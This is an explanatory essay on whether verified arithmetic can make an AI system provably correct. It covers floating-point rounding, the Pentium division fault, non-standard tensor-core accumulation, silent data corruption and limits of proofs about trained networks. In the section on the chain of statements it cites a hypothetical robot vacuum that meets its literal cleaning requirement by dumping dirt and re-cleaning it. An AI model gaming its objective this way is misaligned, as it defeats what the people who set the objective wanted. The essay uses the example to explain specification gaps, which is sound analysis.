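# Can formally verified arithmetic make an AI system provably correct?

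## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Formal verification means proving that a computer system meets a precise mathematical statement of what it must do, for every input the statement covers. Either a machine checks the argument step by step, or an algorithm works through all the cases. Arithmetic is one of its clear successes. Intel lost $475 million over the first Pentium processor, which divided numbers wrongly on very rare inputs. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Require Progress Across all of Computer Science* (Hager, Bryant and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company then developed tools to check its arithmetic circuits for all possible data.

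Modern AI systems, such as chatbots and image classifiers, produce their output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. This raises the hope that proving the arithmetic correct would also prove the AI system correct.

The strong version of the claim is that an AI system is provably correct if proofs cover every operation it runs on. The weak version is that verified operations are necessary, but further proofs must build on them. A proof about a running system depends on some established fact about how the machine calculates, even if that fact is only a limit on the size of its errors.

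Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, come close to stating the weak form. They want engineers to be able to build AI systems "on top of verified substrates", and say it should also be possible to verify the designs of the AI systems themselves. They expect verifiable low-level software and hardware to eliminate large classes of bugs. But they make safety guarantees for very large systems conditional on a well-understood theory of how the properties of components carry over to the whole. The strong form omits this condition, even though the only components it relies on are adders and multipliers.

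No prominent researcher appears to defend the strong form of the claim. The nearest published case is a single-author preprint, *From Fuzzy to Exact* (Ren, 2026), which proposes a chip that calculates with exact fractions, so that three thirds make exactly one, and calls the design the first "Provably Correct" substrate for artificial general intelligence. That label applies to the substrate, and the proofs are still only planned. Ren intends to define the number system in proof software, check the circuit against that definition and model how a cluster of such chips recovers from faults. Elsewhere in the preprint, Ren makes the broader claim that every step in a model's written reasoning becomes "an error-free, verifiable deduction". But the design would certify only that the model picks the same next word that an exact calculation would have picked. If training has left the model inclined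 towards a false step, exact arithmetic will not correct it. Ren's experiments do not test whether the model's reasoning is correct, since they are numerical simulations, such as finding the sign of a polynomial near its root, and involve no language tasks.

People who prove software correct for a living tend to disown the idea of a provably correct AI system. In the LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a formal-methods practitioner lists writing alignment into a specification and proving the AI "correct" as the "strawiest man" version of the field's ambitions. The strong form of the claim is therefore best treated as a position to test. It is still worth testing because people can easily carry the words "provably correct" over from one object to another, such as from the arithmetic to the whole AI system.

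### Networks, weights and arithmetic

A neural network is a web of simple units joined by connections, each of which carries a number called a weight. A unit multiplies every incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A network with a single unit and two inputs might compute

y = max(0, 0.5·x₁ + 0.25·x₂).

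With both inputs at 1, the output is 0.75. Changing the second weight from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the output to 1.25, so the network computes a different function with the same two multiplications and one addition. Large models have billions of weights, and training sets them automatically by repeatedly adjusting them so that the outputs better fit a large set of example data. Hager and colleagues describe the weights as the actual "program", which an algorithm derives from data inside a framework that people wrote. No engineer wrote down the function that a trained network computes, so there is no design document to verify it against.

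The arithmetic substrate consists of the number formats, operations, circuits and low-level routines that these calculations run on. Most of it uses floating point, the usual computer format for fractional numbers, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. This rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different answer from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

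Verified arithmetic is an implementation of arithmetic for which someone has proved that each operation returns the result its specification prescribes. That result is usually rounded, so verified arithmetic need not be exact. An adder that rounds as its specification requires is correct, but over a billion additions the rounding errors can accumulate and move the total away from the true sum.

Computers round numbers, so "the network" can mean two things. The real-number network is the textbook ideal, computed without rounding. The deployed network is the computation that runs, including its number format, order of operations, compiler and hardware. An implementation gap is any difference between the deployed network and the version a proof is about.

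### Specifications, proofs and checkers

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) defines a formal specification as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". A specification for the one-unit network might be that the output is at most 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1. Neither product can exceed its weight, so the sum cannot exceed 0.75. This proves the specification for infinitely many inputs, which testing individual values could not do. Proofs about programs usually use induction. Every whole number can be reached from zero by repeatedly adding one, so if a property holds for zero, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for one number, it holds for all of them. The same reasoning works on programs because they are built from small pieces by fixed rules.

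A public contest for fast numerical routines on graphics chips, held in the summer of 2026, showed how far testing falls short of proof. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited the five best entries for one standard task, splitting a matrix into two simpler factors. All five had passed every accuracy test in the contest, and the winner ran 107 times faster than the baseline. The researchers drew 1,050 new test cases from the contest's own generator and checked the results with the contest's own checker. The winner failed 155 of them, and the most reliable of the five failed three. The baseline passed them all, but that doesn't guarantee it is accurate on other inputs, whereas a proved error bound covers every input that satisfies its assumptions.

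In a formal proof, each step applies a fixed logical rule, so a machine can check the proof. A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI models, write such proofs and have them checked. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Their libraries are large but focus heavily on pure mathematics. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched Mathlib, the main Lean library, and found 13 theorems and lemmas about the accuracy or convergence of numerical methods among roughly 182,000. Anyone verifying a network's arithmetic therefore has little existing material to build on.

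Proofs are becoming easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is the company's own account, and it concerns ordinary software rather than trained networks. Easier proofs also don't remove the need for a specification. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first define how the application should behave.

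Two more terms, soundness and the trusted base, concern how far to believe a proof once a checker has accepted it. A verifier or proof checker is sound if everything it accepts is true of the object it was given, though it may reject true statements or run out of time on them. The trusted base is everything a proof relies on without proving it: the checker, the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and the axioms. For example, according to Lean (2026), SampCert, a library that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, relies on more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and runs in an Amazon cloud service, but its code reaches the machine through a custom extraction tool instead of Lean's compiler. The extraction tool is therefore part of the trusted base, because a fault in it could corrupt the running code without invalidating the proof.

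### Correct with respect to what?

Seshia and colleagues define verified AI as the goal of designing AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness "with respect to mathematically-specified requirements". Correctness here means meeting those requirements. In their account, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. It outputs yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property.

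A system is thus correct only relative to a specification and some assumptions about its surroundings. The one-unit network with weights 0.5 and 0.25 is correct with respect to "the output is at most 1" but incorrect with respect to "the output is at least 0.1", because two zero inputs give zero. If the second weight is raised to 0.75, the network also violates the first specification, because two inputs of 1 give 1.25, even though every operation on those inputs is exact.

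Arithmetic, too, is verified against a specification. The proof shows that an adder follows a rounding rule, and that rule doesn't cover the AI system's weights or outputs. The phrase "provably correct AI" is incomplete without a specification that the AI is proved to meet. In a press release, the start-up Lanyon AI (2026) does name one, claiming that code from its AI agent cannot fail to match the code's formal specification. But the company also says that a language model writes that specification, so the guarantee applies only after the least predictable part of the system has produced it.

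"Verifiable AI" means something different from "provably correct AI". *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to let a customer detect whether a server has substituted a different model for the promised one. A bad model would pass this check as long as it was the one the server had promised to run.

The parts of a system that learn are hard to specify. Seshia and colleagues give the example of the module in a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects, which is hard to specify because nobody has a formula for what a person looks like. They suggest specifying instead that the whole car must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This requirement is easy to write down, but the proof then has to cover the sensors, the brakes and the street.

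### The chain of statements

Between a verified multiplication and an AI system that does what people want lie six statements. Each can be true while another is false.

| Link | What has to be true | Question for whoever makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Each basic operation returns the result its specification prescribes. | Which operations did you prove, in which number format, against which rule? |
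| Program | Code, compiler and hardware combine the operations into the network that the proof describes. | Is the object in your proof the computation that runs? |
| Trained network | With its actual weights, the network has the stated property for every input covered. | What did you prove about these weights, and for which inputs? |
| Specification | The stated property matches what people want. | What bad behaviour would still satisfy your requirement? |
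| World | The assumptions about the surroundings hold where the system works. | What must be true outside the computer? |
| Checker | The software that accepted the proof is sound, and its trusted base works. | What do I have to take on trust? |

The strong form amounts to establishing the operation link and inferring the rest.

Evidence for one link can provide none for the link beside it. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026), language models wrote a graphics-chip routine for the sigmoid, a function common in neural networks, and a tool built on Lean proved it equivalent to a reference version. Lean has no exact model of how the chip computes the exponential in the sigmoid, but the proof succeeds because both versions apply the same exponential to the same number. The proof is evidence about the program but not about the chip's exponential operation, since it would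 hold however badly the chip computed exponentials.

The program link can also break because a verifier usually works on an exported copy of the model. *TorchLean* (2026), a project to define neural networks inside Lean, is motivated by the risk that a proof covers one object "while the deployed system executes another".

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives the standard form of the verification problem for a trained network: given a network F, a set of inputs X and a property P, decide whether P(F, z) holds for every z in X. A typical property is that the network's label stays the same across the whole set. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as networks grow. The same paper points to rapid advances in verifiers, while the practitioner on LessWrong calls aiming formal methods at the learned component "a nonstarter".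 Researchers have produced proofs about toy transformers, small versions of the networks behind today's language models, but the practitioner thinks the same approach would take too many resources on anything like a state-of-the-art model. The two views are compatible if the advances concern narrow properties, such as an unchanged label, and the pessimism concerns state-of-the-art language models.

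Russell and colleagues separate the specification link from the world link by stating a theorem about an agent as a conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. One way a verified agent can still fail is if φ is false in the real world. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic, let alone model how they behave. Tegmark and Omohundro nonetheless base their argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023) on the view that proof is the strongest tool for controlling advanced AI.

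The other way is for ψ to be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which fully meets that requirement by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people want. In their view, no proof can close this gap in any straightforward way, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to prove the specification against.

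Every proof in the chain depends on the proof checker. Proof checkers have had soundness errors, and *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* describes one that let through a bogus proof of a famous open problem. More often, the question is where the trusted base ends. TorchLean's page on Reservoir, the public index of Lean packages, states that outside code computes the numerical values when the software uses a graphics chip, and that the Lean proofs do not cover this code.

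## Finding out what has been proved about the arithmetic

A claim of verified arithmetic usually rests on a rule from IEEE 754, the international standard for floating point. A floating-point number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two, and a format's precision is the maximum number of binary digits in that whole number. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists the precision of the formats on current AI chips. The ordinary 32-bit format has 24 binary digits and the standard 16-bit format has 11. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits but a wider range, has 8, and one of the 8-bit formats has only 4. Representable numbers lie further apart as they grow. Bfloat16 can represent every whole number from 128 to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512.

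The exact sum or product of two such numbers often falls between two neighbours. By default, IEEE 754 requires the processor to return the nearest representable number or, in a tie, the neighbour whose last digit is even. The usual theorem about a verified adder, multiplier, divider or square-root unit is that it does this for every input. For an operation ∘ on two numbers, a consequence is

computed(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

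Here u is 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p digits, so each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in the 32-bit format and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) in bfloat16. The formula assumes that the result is neither too large for the format nor too close to zero to keep all p digits.

The theorem covers a short list of operations. IEEE 754 recommends correct rounding for functions such as the exponential but does not require it, and language models calculate exponentials constantly. So when someone says "the arithmetic" is verified, it is worth checking whether that includes the exponential.

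### The Pentium fault and the proofs that followed

Intel's first Pentium broke the rounding rule for division. In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, traced odd results in his work on prime numbers to the chip. The best-known example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but the Pentium returned 1.33374. Intel estimated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion random divisions, but it eventually offered every owner a replacement, at a cost of $475 million.

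Testing was unlikely to rule out such a fault. Each number in the 64-bit format stores 52 fraction bits, so a pair of numbers has 2¹⁰⁴ possible combinations of fractions, even before counting different exponents. A machine that checked a billion divisions a second would need more than 600 trillion years to check them all.

A proof avoids this by following the method of division. The Pentium used a form of long division in base 4. At each step the chip multiplies the current remainder r by 4, picks a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and subtracts q times the divisor d:

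new r = 4r − q·d.

To save time, the division algorithm picks each quotient digit q from a table, using only the leading digits of the remainder and the divisor d. Later digits can correct a slightly poor choice because they can be negative. But together they can correct an error of at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, which adds up to 2/3, so the remainder must stay between −⅔d and ⅔d.

The proof has to establish that condition, and it does so by induction. If the remainder r is in range before a step, then 4r is at most 8/3 of d, and subtracting 2d brings it back to at most ⅔d. The rest of the proof checks, for each cell of the table, that the stored digit returns every remainder covered by the cell to the permitted range. In the Pentium, five cells that should have held 2 held 0. For a remainder in one of those cells, the chip subtracted nothing, and the new remainder could be as large as 8/3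 of d, four times the limit. No later digits could correct the error. An attempted proof would have failed at exactly those five cells.

In a proof assistant, the engineer first defines the representable numbers and the rounding rule, then translates the circuit design into the same logic. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) describes the next stage, in which the theorem is the first goal and each command the engineer enters replaces a goal with simpler ones, until none remain. For a divider, the goal splits into the starting case, the induction step and the final rounding, and the induction step splits into a goal for each table cell. Some of these goals are plain calculations, so the checker has to do arithmetic with large numbers itself.

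Several groups completed proofs of this kind in the years after the fault. J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved the division routine of AMD's K5 processor correct in ACL2, a theorem prover based on the programming language Lisp. David Russinoff then used ACL2 to verify multiplication, division and square root for AMD's Athlon. At Intel, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify division, square root and functions such as the sine for the Itanium processor. His proofs show that the exponential and related functions can also be verified, though the theorem usually establishes a tight error bound instead of perfect rounding. In 2011, Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond published Flocq, a library for the proof assistant Rocq. It defines floating-point formats of any precision and supplies the basic lemmas about rounding, so someone verifying a new numerical program need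 not start from the definition of a rounded number.

These are strong results. For the operations and designs they cover, they rule out every fault of the Pentium's kind.

### From one operation to a sum of products

A single unit in a neural network may add up 4096 products, and each step rounds the result of the step before. The correct-rounding theorem still gives a guarantee for the total, though a weaker one. Each product picks up one factor of (1 + δ) when it is formed and at most one more at each addition it passes through. For n products that makes at most n factors, and multiplying out the worst case gives the standard bound:

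|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ|), where γ = nu/(1 − nu).

The bound requires nu to be less than 1. With n = 4096 and the 32-bit format, nu is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², so γ is about 0.000244. If all the products are positive, the computed sum is within about 0.024% of the exact one. If they have mixed signs, the guarantee can be much weaker, because the bound is a fraction of the sum of the products' absolute values, which may be far larger than the exact sum. For example, if the absolute values add up to 1000 but the exact sum is 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.244, so even the sign of the answer is uncertain. Actual errors are usually much smaller because roundings up and down partly offset each other, but we can't assume this in a proof.

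If the chip keeps the running total in bfloat16, nu is 4096/256 = 16, and the standard theorem gives no bound. A sharper theorem by Claude-Pierre Jeannerod and Siegfried Rump replaces γ with nu and drops the condition, but it allows an error of up to 16 times the sum of the absolute products, which is too large to be useful. Adding 1 to a bfloat16 total 4096 times, starting from zero, is enough to produce a large error. The total climbs correctly to 256. The next exact sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the tie rule rounds it back to 256. The same happens with every later addition, so the final answer is 256 instead of 4096, even though all 4096 additions obeyed IEEE 754.

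AI chips usually take bfloat16 numbers as inputs but keep the running total in a wider format. "Verified bfloat16 arithmetic" could therefore refer to the inputs, the total or both, and the guarantee depends mostly on the format of the total.

### Sums without rounding

Sums of products of 8-bit integers can be computed exactly. A signed 8-bit integer lies between −128 and 127, so the product of two is at most 128 × 128 = 2¹⁴ in size, and a sum of 4096 = 2¹² such products is at most 2²⁶. A signed 32-bit integer holds values up to almost 2³¹, so the total cannot overflow. Integer addition doesn't round, so the result is exact in any order of addition, unlike a floating-point sum. This calculation proves this for all 8-bit inputs and weights, and it also works for sums of up to about 131,000 products.

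Some precision is lost before the addition, when engineers convert the trained weights to whole numbers by dividing them by a scale and rounding. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.374 becomes 37, which stands for 0.37. The sum is exact for the rounded weights, but how far it is from the sum with the original weights has to be worked out separately.

Fixed-point arithmetic generalises the idea by counting every number in some small fixed unit, such as 1/65,536. Addition is again exact unless it overflows. But with that unit a signed 32-bit number reaches only about 32,768, while bfloat16 reaches 3.4 × 10³⁸ with only 16 bits. The designer therefore has to know in advance how large every intermediate value can get. Multiplication still needs either rounding or extra digits.

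A system can also keep floating-point inputs and make only the sum exact. Ulrich Kulisch proposed a register wide enough to hold any product of two floating-point numbers without losing a digit, so that rounding happens once, at the end. For the standard 16-bit format, products range from 2⁻⁴⁸ to just under 2³², so the register needs 80 digits plus some room for the total to grow. For bfloat16, which has a wider range, it needs more than 520. Every addition then involves a number many times longer than the 24 digits of an ordinary 32-bit total, which requires more chip area, more energy or more time.

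Haynes (2026) states the conditions for such a register, now often called a quire, in *Decidable By Construction*, a compiler proposal from the author's own company. The sum is exact if every product and every partial sum fits, but any error already in the inputs remains. At least one commercial AI chip has used a partial version. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, tested AMD's MI100 and found that it adds four products of standard 16-bit numbers to the running total exactly, then rounds once to 32 bits. A sum of 4096 products is therefore still rounded 1024 times. AMD's next two generations of chips no longer add exactly.

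### The case for verified numerical computing

Exactness is often impractical, and it isn't always needed. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, argues for proving limits on the error instead. In an online debate about formal verification, he says that engineers who estimate a system's chance of failure should get answers backed by mathematical proof. He blames many failures and deaths on a culture in the United States of asking specialists to judge whether code is "numerically stable", though he cites no cases in the debate. He contrasts this with a European tradition of verified scientific computing, whose programs return a range that provably contains the true solution.

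The simplest such method is interval arithmetic. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for each value, and after each operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. If the processor rounds correctly, the true value always stays between the bounds. Verified arithmetic helps directly here, because a faulty divider could, without warning, produce an interval that doesn't contain the true value.

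The intervals can become too wide to be useful. Omohundro's example is x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1. Cutting the input range into ten pieces narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1, but the number of combinations of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Omohundro accepts that bounding a large network such as a transformer may not be fruitful, and would rather have an AI system write a simpler program along with a proof that the program is safe.

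A sceptic in the same debate predicted that proofs would fail because graphics chips are unpredictable and number formats vary. Omohundro replied that proofs need only put bounds on a chip's behaviour, not reproduce it, and that as far as he knew the formats were all precisely defined. He is right about the bounds, but precisely defined formats are not enough, because a proof must also account for what the chip does with the numbers.

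### Matrix units outside the standard

Most of the arithmetic in a modern AI system runs on special circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products in one go. NVIDIA calls them tensor cores and AMD calls them matrix cores. Khattak and Mikaitis found that NVIDIA's low-precision tensor cores do not follow IEEE 754, and they explain why. Tidying up and rounding after every multiplication and addition would take expensive extra circuitry, and AI workloads tend to tolerate rounding errors. (The tensor cores for 64-bit numbers do comply, but AI models rarely use that format.)

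A tensor core instead lines up all the products in a group with the largest one, cuts off the digits that extend too far to the right, and adds what is left. Measurements by Khattak and Mikaitis show that the size of the group and the number of digits kept after the binary point vary from chip to chip. The result is 32-bit in all of these cases.

| NVIDIA chip | Input format | Products added at once | Fraction digits kept |
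|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 4 | 23 |
| A100 | 16-bit | 8 | 24 |
| H100 | 16-bit | 16 | 25 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 32 | 25 |

Precision can vary even on a single chip. The H100 has another instruction for 8-bit inputs that first converts them to the 16-bit format and keeps more digits than the instruction in the table.

The strangest result came when the V100 added 2.25 and two products of 2⁻²³ each. The chip returned the exact sum, 2.25 + 2⁻²², when it formed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but it lost both small products and returned 2.25 when it formed 2.25 as 1 × 2.25. It stores the two versions of 2.25 with the binary point in different places, and in the second it cuts off the bits that would hold the small products. Under IEEE 754, equal products would lead to the same sum, so a proof that assumes the standard does not hold for this chip, even for three products.

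A manufacturer could publish the true behaviour of its arithmetic and prove that its circuits match it. But NVIDIA's programming documentation leaves accumulation order and rounding "unspecified", as quoted in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders have had to reconstruct an exact description, though NVIDIA presumably has one in-house.

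Valpey and colleagues modelled the arithmetic of three generations of tensor cores using an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas or proves that none exist. They wrote formulas for two possible designs, asked the solver for inputs on which the designs would disagree, ran those inputs on the real chip and discarded the design whose answer did not match the chip's. They found that the chips cut digits off before adding. Earlier work had concluded that the chips round sums towards zero, which can give a different result. The model also showed that, of two published methods for getting accurate 32-bit products out of 16-bit tensor cores, the newer is less accurate for certain inputs, although it was designed to be more accurate. Valpey and colleagues note that earlier formalisations of floating point, including those in Rocq, follow IEEE 754 and do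 not provide for an accumulator that cuts digits off before adding.

A reconstructed model can support proofs, but the evidence for the model comes from tests. Khattak and Mikaitis compared theirs with the chips on ten million random inputs per run, but a single 8-bit operation with 16 products has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. They learned of one quirk in the handling of extremely small numbers only after a user reported that the model and the chip disagreed. Khattak and colleagues also contradict an earlier study of the AMD MI100, which had concluded that the chip keeps only three extra digits when it lines up the products. An error bound is more robust than an exact model because it needs only the group size and a safe lower limit on the digits kept, but even those two numbers come from experiments unless the manufacturer guarantees them.

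The missing digits can have visible effects. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit floating-point numbers on NVIDIA's H800, a chip closely related to the H100. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the H800 kept only about 14 digits in its running totals. In a trial multiplication of two random matrices, with 4096 products in each sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2%, even though the tensor cores worked as NVIDIA had built them. To reduce the error, DeepSeek's engineers moved the partial totals to ordinary 32-bit adders after every 128 products. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company asked chip makers for more precise accumulation, and the B200 does keep more digits.

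### Correct designs on defective chips

A hardware proof is about a design, and it assumes that every transistor on the finished chip behaves as that design requires. On some chips, this assumption is false. When such a chip returns a wrong answer without crashing or reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption.

Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, trace lasting faults of this kind to three causes: defects that factory testing misses, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some faults hold one digit permanently at 0 or 1. Others slow a signal slightly, so that it arrives late only at certain voltages or clock speeds. A chip with this second type of fault can pass a test and still miscalculate later.

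Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that hardware engineers used to worry about. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips, the size Meta used to train its Llama 3 model, would contain around 16 faulty ones. Tyagi and colleagues cite Meta's count of six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of that training run. During the training run described in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system repeated about 0.25% of steps because their measurements looked suspicious, and hardware corruption turned out to have caused 6% of the repeats. That is roughly one training step in 6,700. The true rate may be higher, since a wrong result that left the measurements looking normal would not have triggered a repeat.

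The damage a fault does depends on where it occurs. An error in a number's exponent can turn 3.141 into 3248, while an error in its last digit may change almost nothing. Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in NVIDIA's H100 design and copied the resulting error patterns into 7,664 training runs. Training mostly withstood rare faults, but faults in some critical circuits, and in some number formats, made it collapse even at moderate rates. Another simulation study, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), found that most bit-flip errors flipped more than one bit, so experiments that flip one bit at a time can be misleading.

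A proof about a chip's design cannot find defects in individual chips, so operators look for them by repeating calculations. Google's Ironwood chips rerun randomly chosen operations on neighbouring circuits during idle moments, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that this has exposed defective units that every other screening method had missed. Meta runs the same calculation on all the chips in a machine, compares the results, and takes the machine out of service if one chip's result differs from all the others. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta reports that this check catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the chip vendor's tool, and that the problem grows with the size of the cluster. These checks provide statistical evidence about particular chips at particular times. A buyer should expect to see that evidence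 alongside any proof of the design.

Such checks can catch smaller errors when the arithmetic is exact. A standard test for matrix multiplication adds up the rows of one input matrix, multiplies that total by the other matrix, and compares the answer with the sum of the rows of the result. In floating point the two differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the test needs a tolerance and can miss small faults. With integers that do not overflow, any difference means that something went wrong. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) uses integer checks of this general kind to repair errors as well as detect them. In 60 trials with deliberately injected faults on an NVIDIA tensor core, the method restored the exact result 59 times and recalculated the remaining one.

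## Asking whether correct arithmetic constrains what a model does

Suppose a chip maker has published the exact behaviour of its arithmetic, proved that its circuits match the description and screened out the defective chips. The remaining question is what this implies about an AI system running on those chips.

Take a car in which a single unit controls the emergency brake. The unit receives the car's speed in metres per second and the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, and the car brakes if

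w₁ · speed + w₂ · distance > 0.

A simple controller could brake a car whenever a weighted sum of its speed and its distance from an obstacle is positive. At a speed of 20 and a distance of 30, the weights 2 and −1 give 40 − 30 = 10, so the car brakes. The weights −2 and 1 give −40 + 30 = −10, so it doesn't. Both sums are exact, and every number in them fits even an 8-bit format with four significant binary digits. The first pair of weights makes the car brake whenever the obstacle is less than two seconds away, while the second makes it brake only when the obstacle is more than two seconds away.

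A theorem about the adder and the multiplier applies equally to both cars, because it holds for every pair of numbers the chip can multiply, and each weight is one of those numbers. If a property of one network can be derived from this theorem without using any facts about the network's weights, the property holds for any other weights too. So if the property fails for even one set of weights, it cannot be derived from the theorem alone.

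With weights of 2 for speed and −1 for distance, the car brakes at a speed of 20 and a distance of 30, because 2 · 20 − 30 = 10, which is above 0. With weights of −2 and 1, the same operations give −10, and the car doesn't brake. A theorem about the operations alone holds for both sets of weights, so a proof that the car brakes has to use the weights. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) treats the machine-learned model itself as the object to verify, with safety, robustness, privacy and fairness as examples of properties to check.

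### Floating-point networks can compute any function

This argument would matter less if networks on a correct substrate could compute only a narrow and mostly harmless range of functions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove that the range is as wide as it could be. For any function f, there is a network whose output ν(x) satisfies

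ν(x) = f(x), rounded to the nearest representable number,

for every representable input x between −1 and 1. If the network has several inputs, each must lie in that range.

Older theorems about real-number networks guarantee only that a network can approximate f, and they require f to be continuous, meaning that its value never jumps. Floating-point networks can match f exactly because there are only finitely many inputs. The function f can be a sensible braking rule, its reverse, or a rule that works on every input except one.

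The theorem requires the processor to round each result to the nearest representable number and add the products in a fixed order. The number format needs at least five bits for the exponent and three for the fraction, which bfloat16 and the standard 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats all have. The fixed function that each unit applies to its sum must meet some mild technical requirements. Hwang and colleagues show that correctly rounded versions of eight common functions meet them, including ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The theorem also allows the network to be as large as necessary.

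Correct rounding is thus a premise of the theorem, so proving that a chip rounds correctly helps to establish that, for any function, some network on the chip computes it. The theorem doesn't cover NVIDIA's low-precision tensor cores, which cut digits off instead of rounding, but there is no evident reason this would prevent a network from computing a harmful function.

The result isn't obvious, since constructions that work for real numbers can fail after rounding. One earlier proof relies on a small network that finds the smaller of two numbers x and y by computing ((x + y) − |x − y|)/2. In bfloat16, with x = 1 and y = 1/256, x + y rounds down to 1 and the network returns 1/512 instead of 1/256.

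But rounding also makes networks more expressive. With exact arithmetic, a network whose units only add up weighted inputs can compute only straight-line relationships, however many layers it has. In floating point, the same design can match any function, because rounding bends those lines slightly and the bends can be combined over enough layers. It follows, as Hwang and colleagues show, that some sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications, with no loops or branches, exactly reproduces the results of any floating-point program that always finishes, accepts finite numbers and returns finite or infinite ones. The strong form of the claim relies mostly on these two operations, which are enough to write any such program, good or bad.

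Exact arithmetic, such as Ren's fractions, would not restrict networks much either, because networks with ReLU units can approximate any continuous function even without rounding.

Even a guarantee about the whole network can leave its behaviour largely unconstrained. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, is robust if small changes to an input never change its label. Hwang and colleagues prove that for any robust classifier, even one that labels every image "empty road", there is a network that assigns the same labels and whose robustness can be proved with interval arithmetic.

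These theorems show that suitable networks exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Hwang and colleagues point out that ordinary networks reach over 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. A network of fixed size also can't compute every function, so some properties may hold whatever its weights are.

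### Properties that hold for all weights

The braking unit has one such property. At a fixed speed, w₁ · speed is a constant. Correctly rounded addition and multiplication preserve order, so as the distance grows, the computed sum either never falls or never rises. If the car brakes at 10 metres and at 30 metres, it therefore brakes at every distance in between. The proof depends on verified rounding, since a chip that sometimes returned a smaller result for a larger input could break this pattern. However, the property holds for any weights that don't cause an overflow, including the reversed weights.

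A clamp on the output is more useful. If the sum sets the brake pressure as a percentage, the designer can add a last step:

pressure = max(0, min(100, sum)).

The pressure now stays between 0 and 100 for any weights. Proving this requires only correct comparisons, which involve no rounding, and a rule for "not a number", the value floating point returns for operations such as infinity minus infinity. In the example above, the car with weights 2 and −1 brakes at 10% and the car with −2 and 1 at 0%, both within range. A clamp is strong protection where every value in the range is acceptable, as when it keeps a robot arm below a safe speed. That isn't true of a brake, since 0% is right on an empty road but can be fatal in front of an obstacle.

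Some limits apply to several outputs together, such as a cap of 1 on the combined force in two directions. If a network asks for forces of 3 and 4, their combined size is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the nearest allowed pair, 0.6 and 0.8. Bfloat16 can't represent either number exactly. Both round up, and the combined force comes to about 1.0016, just outside the limit. Haynes therefore treats the finite-precision version of such a step as something to prove separately, either by showing that the result stays within the limit or by stating a tolerance. Verified arithmetic helps by supplying the error bound.

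A designer can also limit how sharply the output reacts to its inputs. One way is to divide the braking sum by the size of the weights:

score = (w₁ · speed + w₂ · distance) / (|w₁| + |w₂|).

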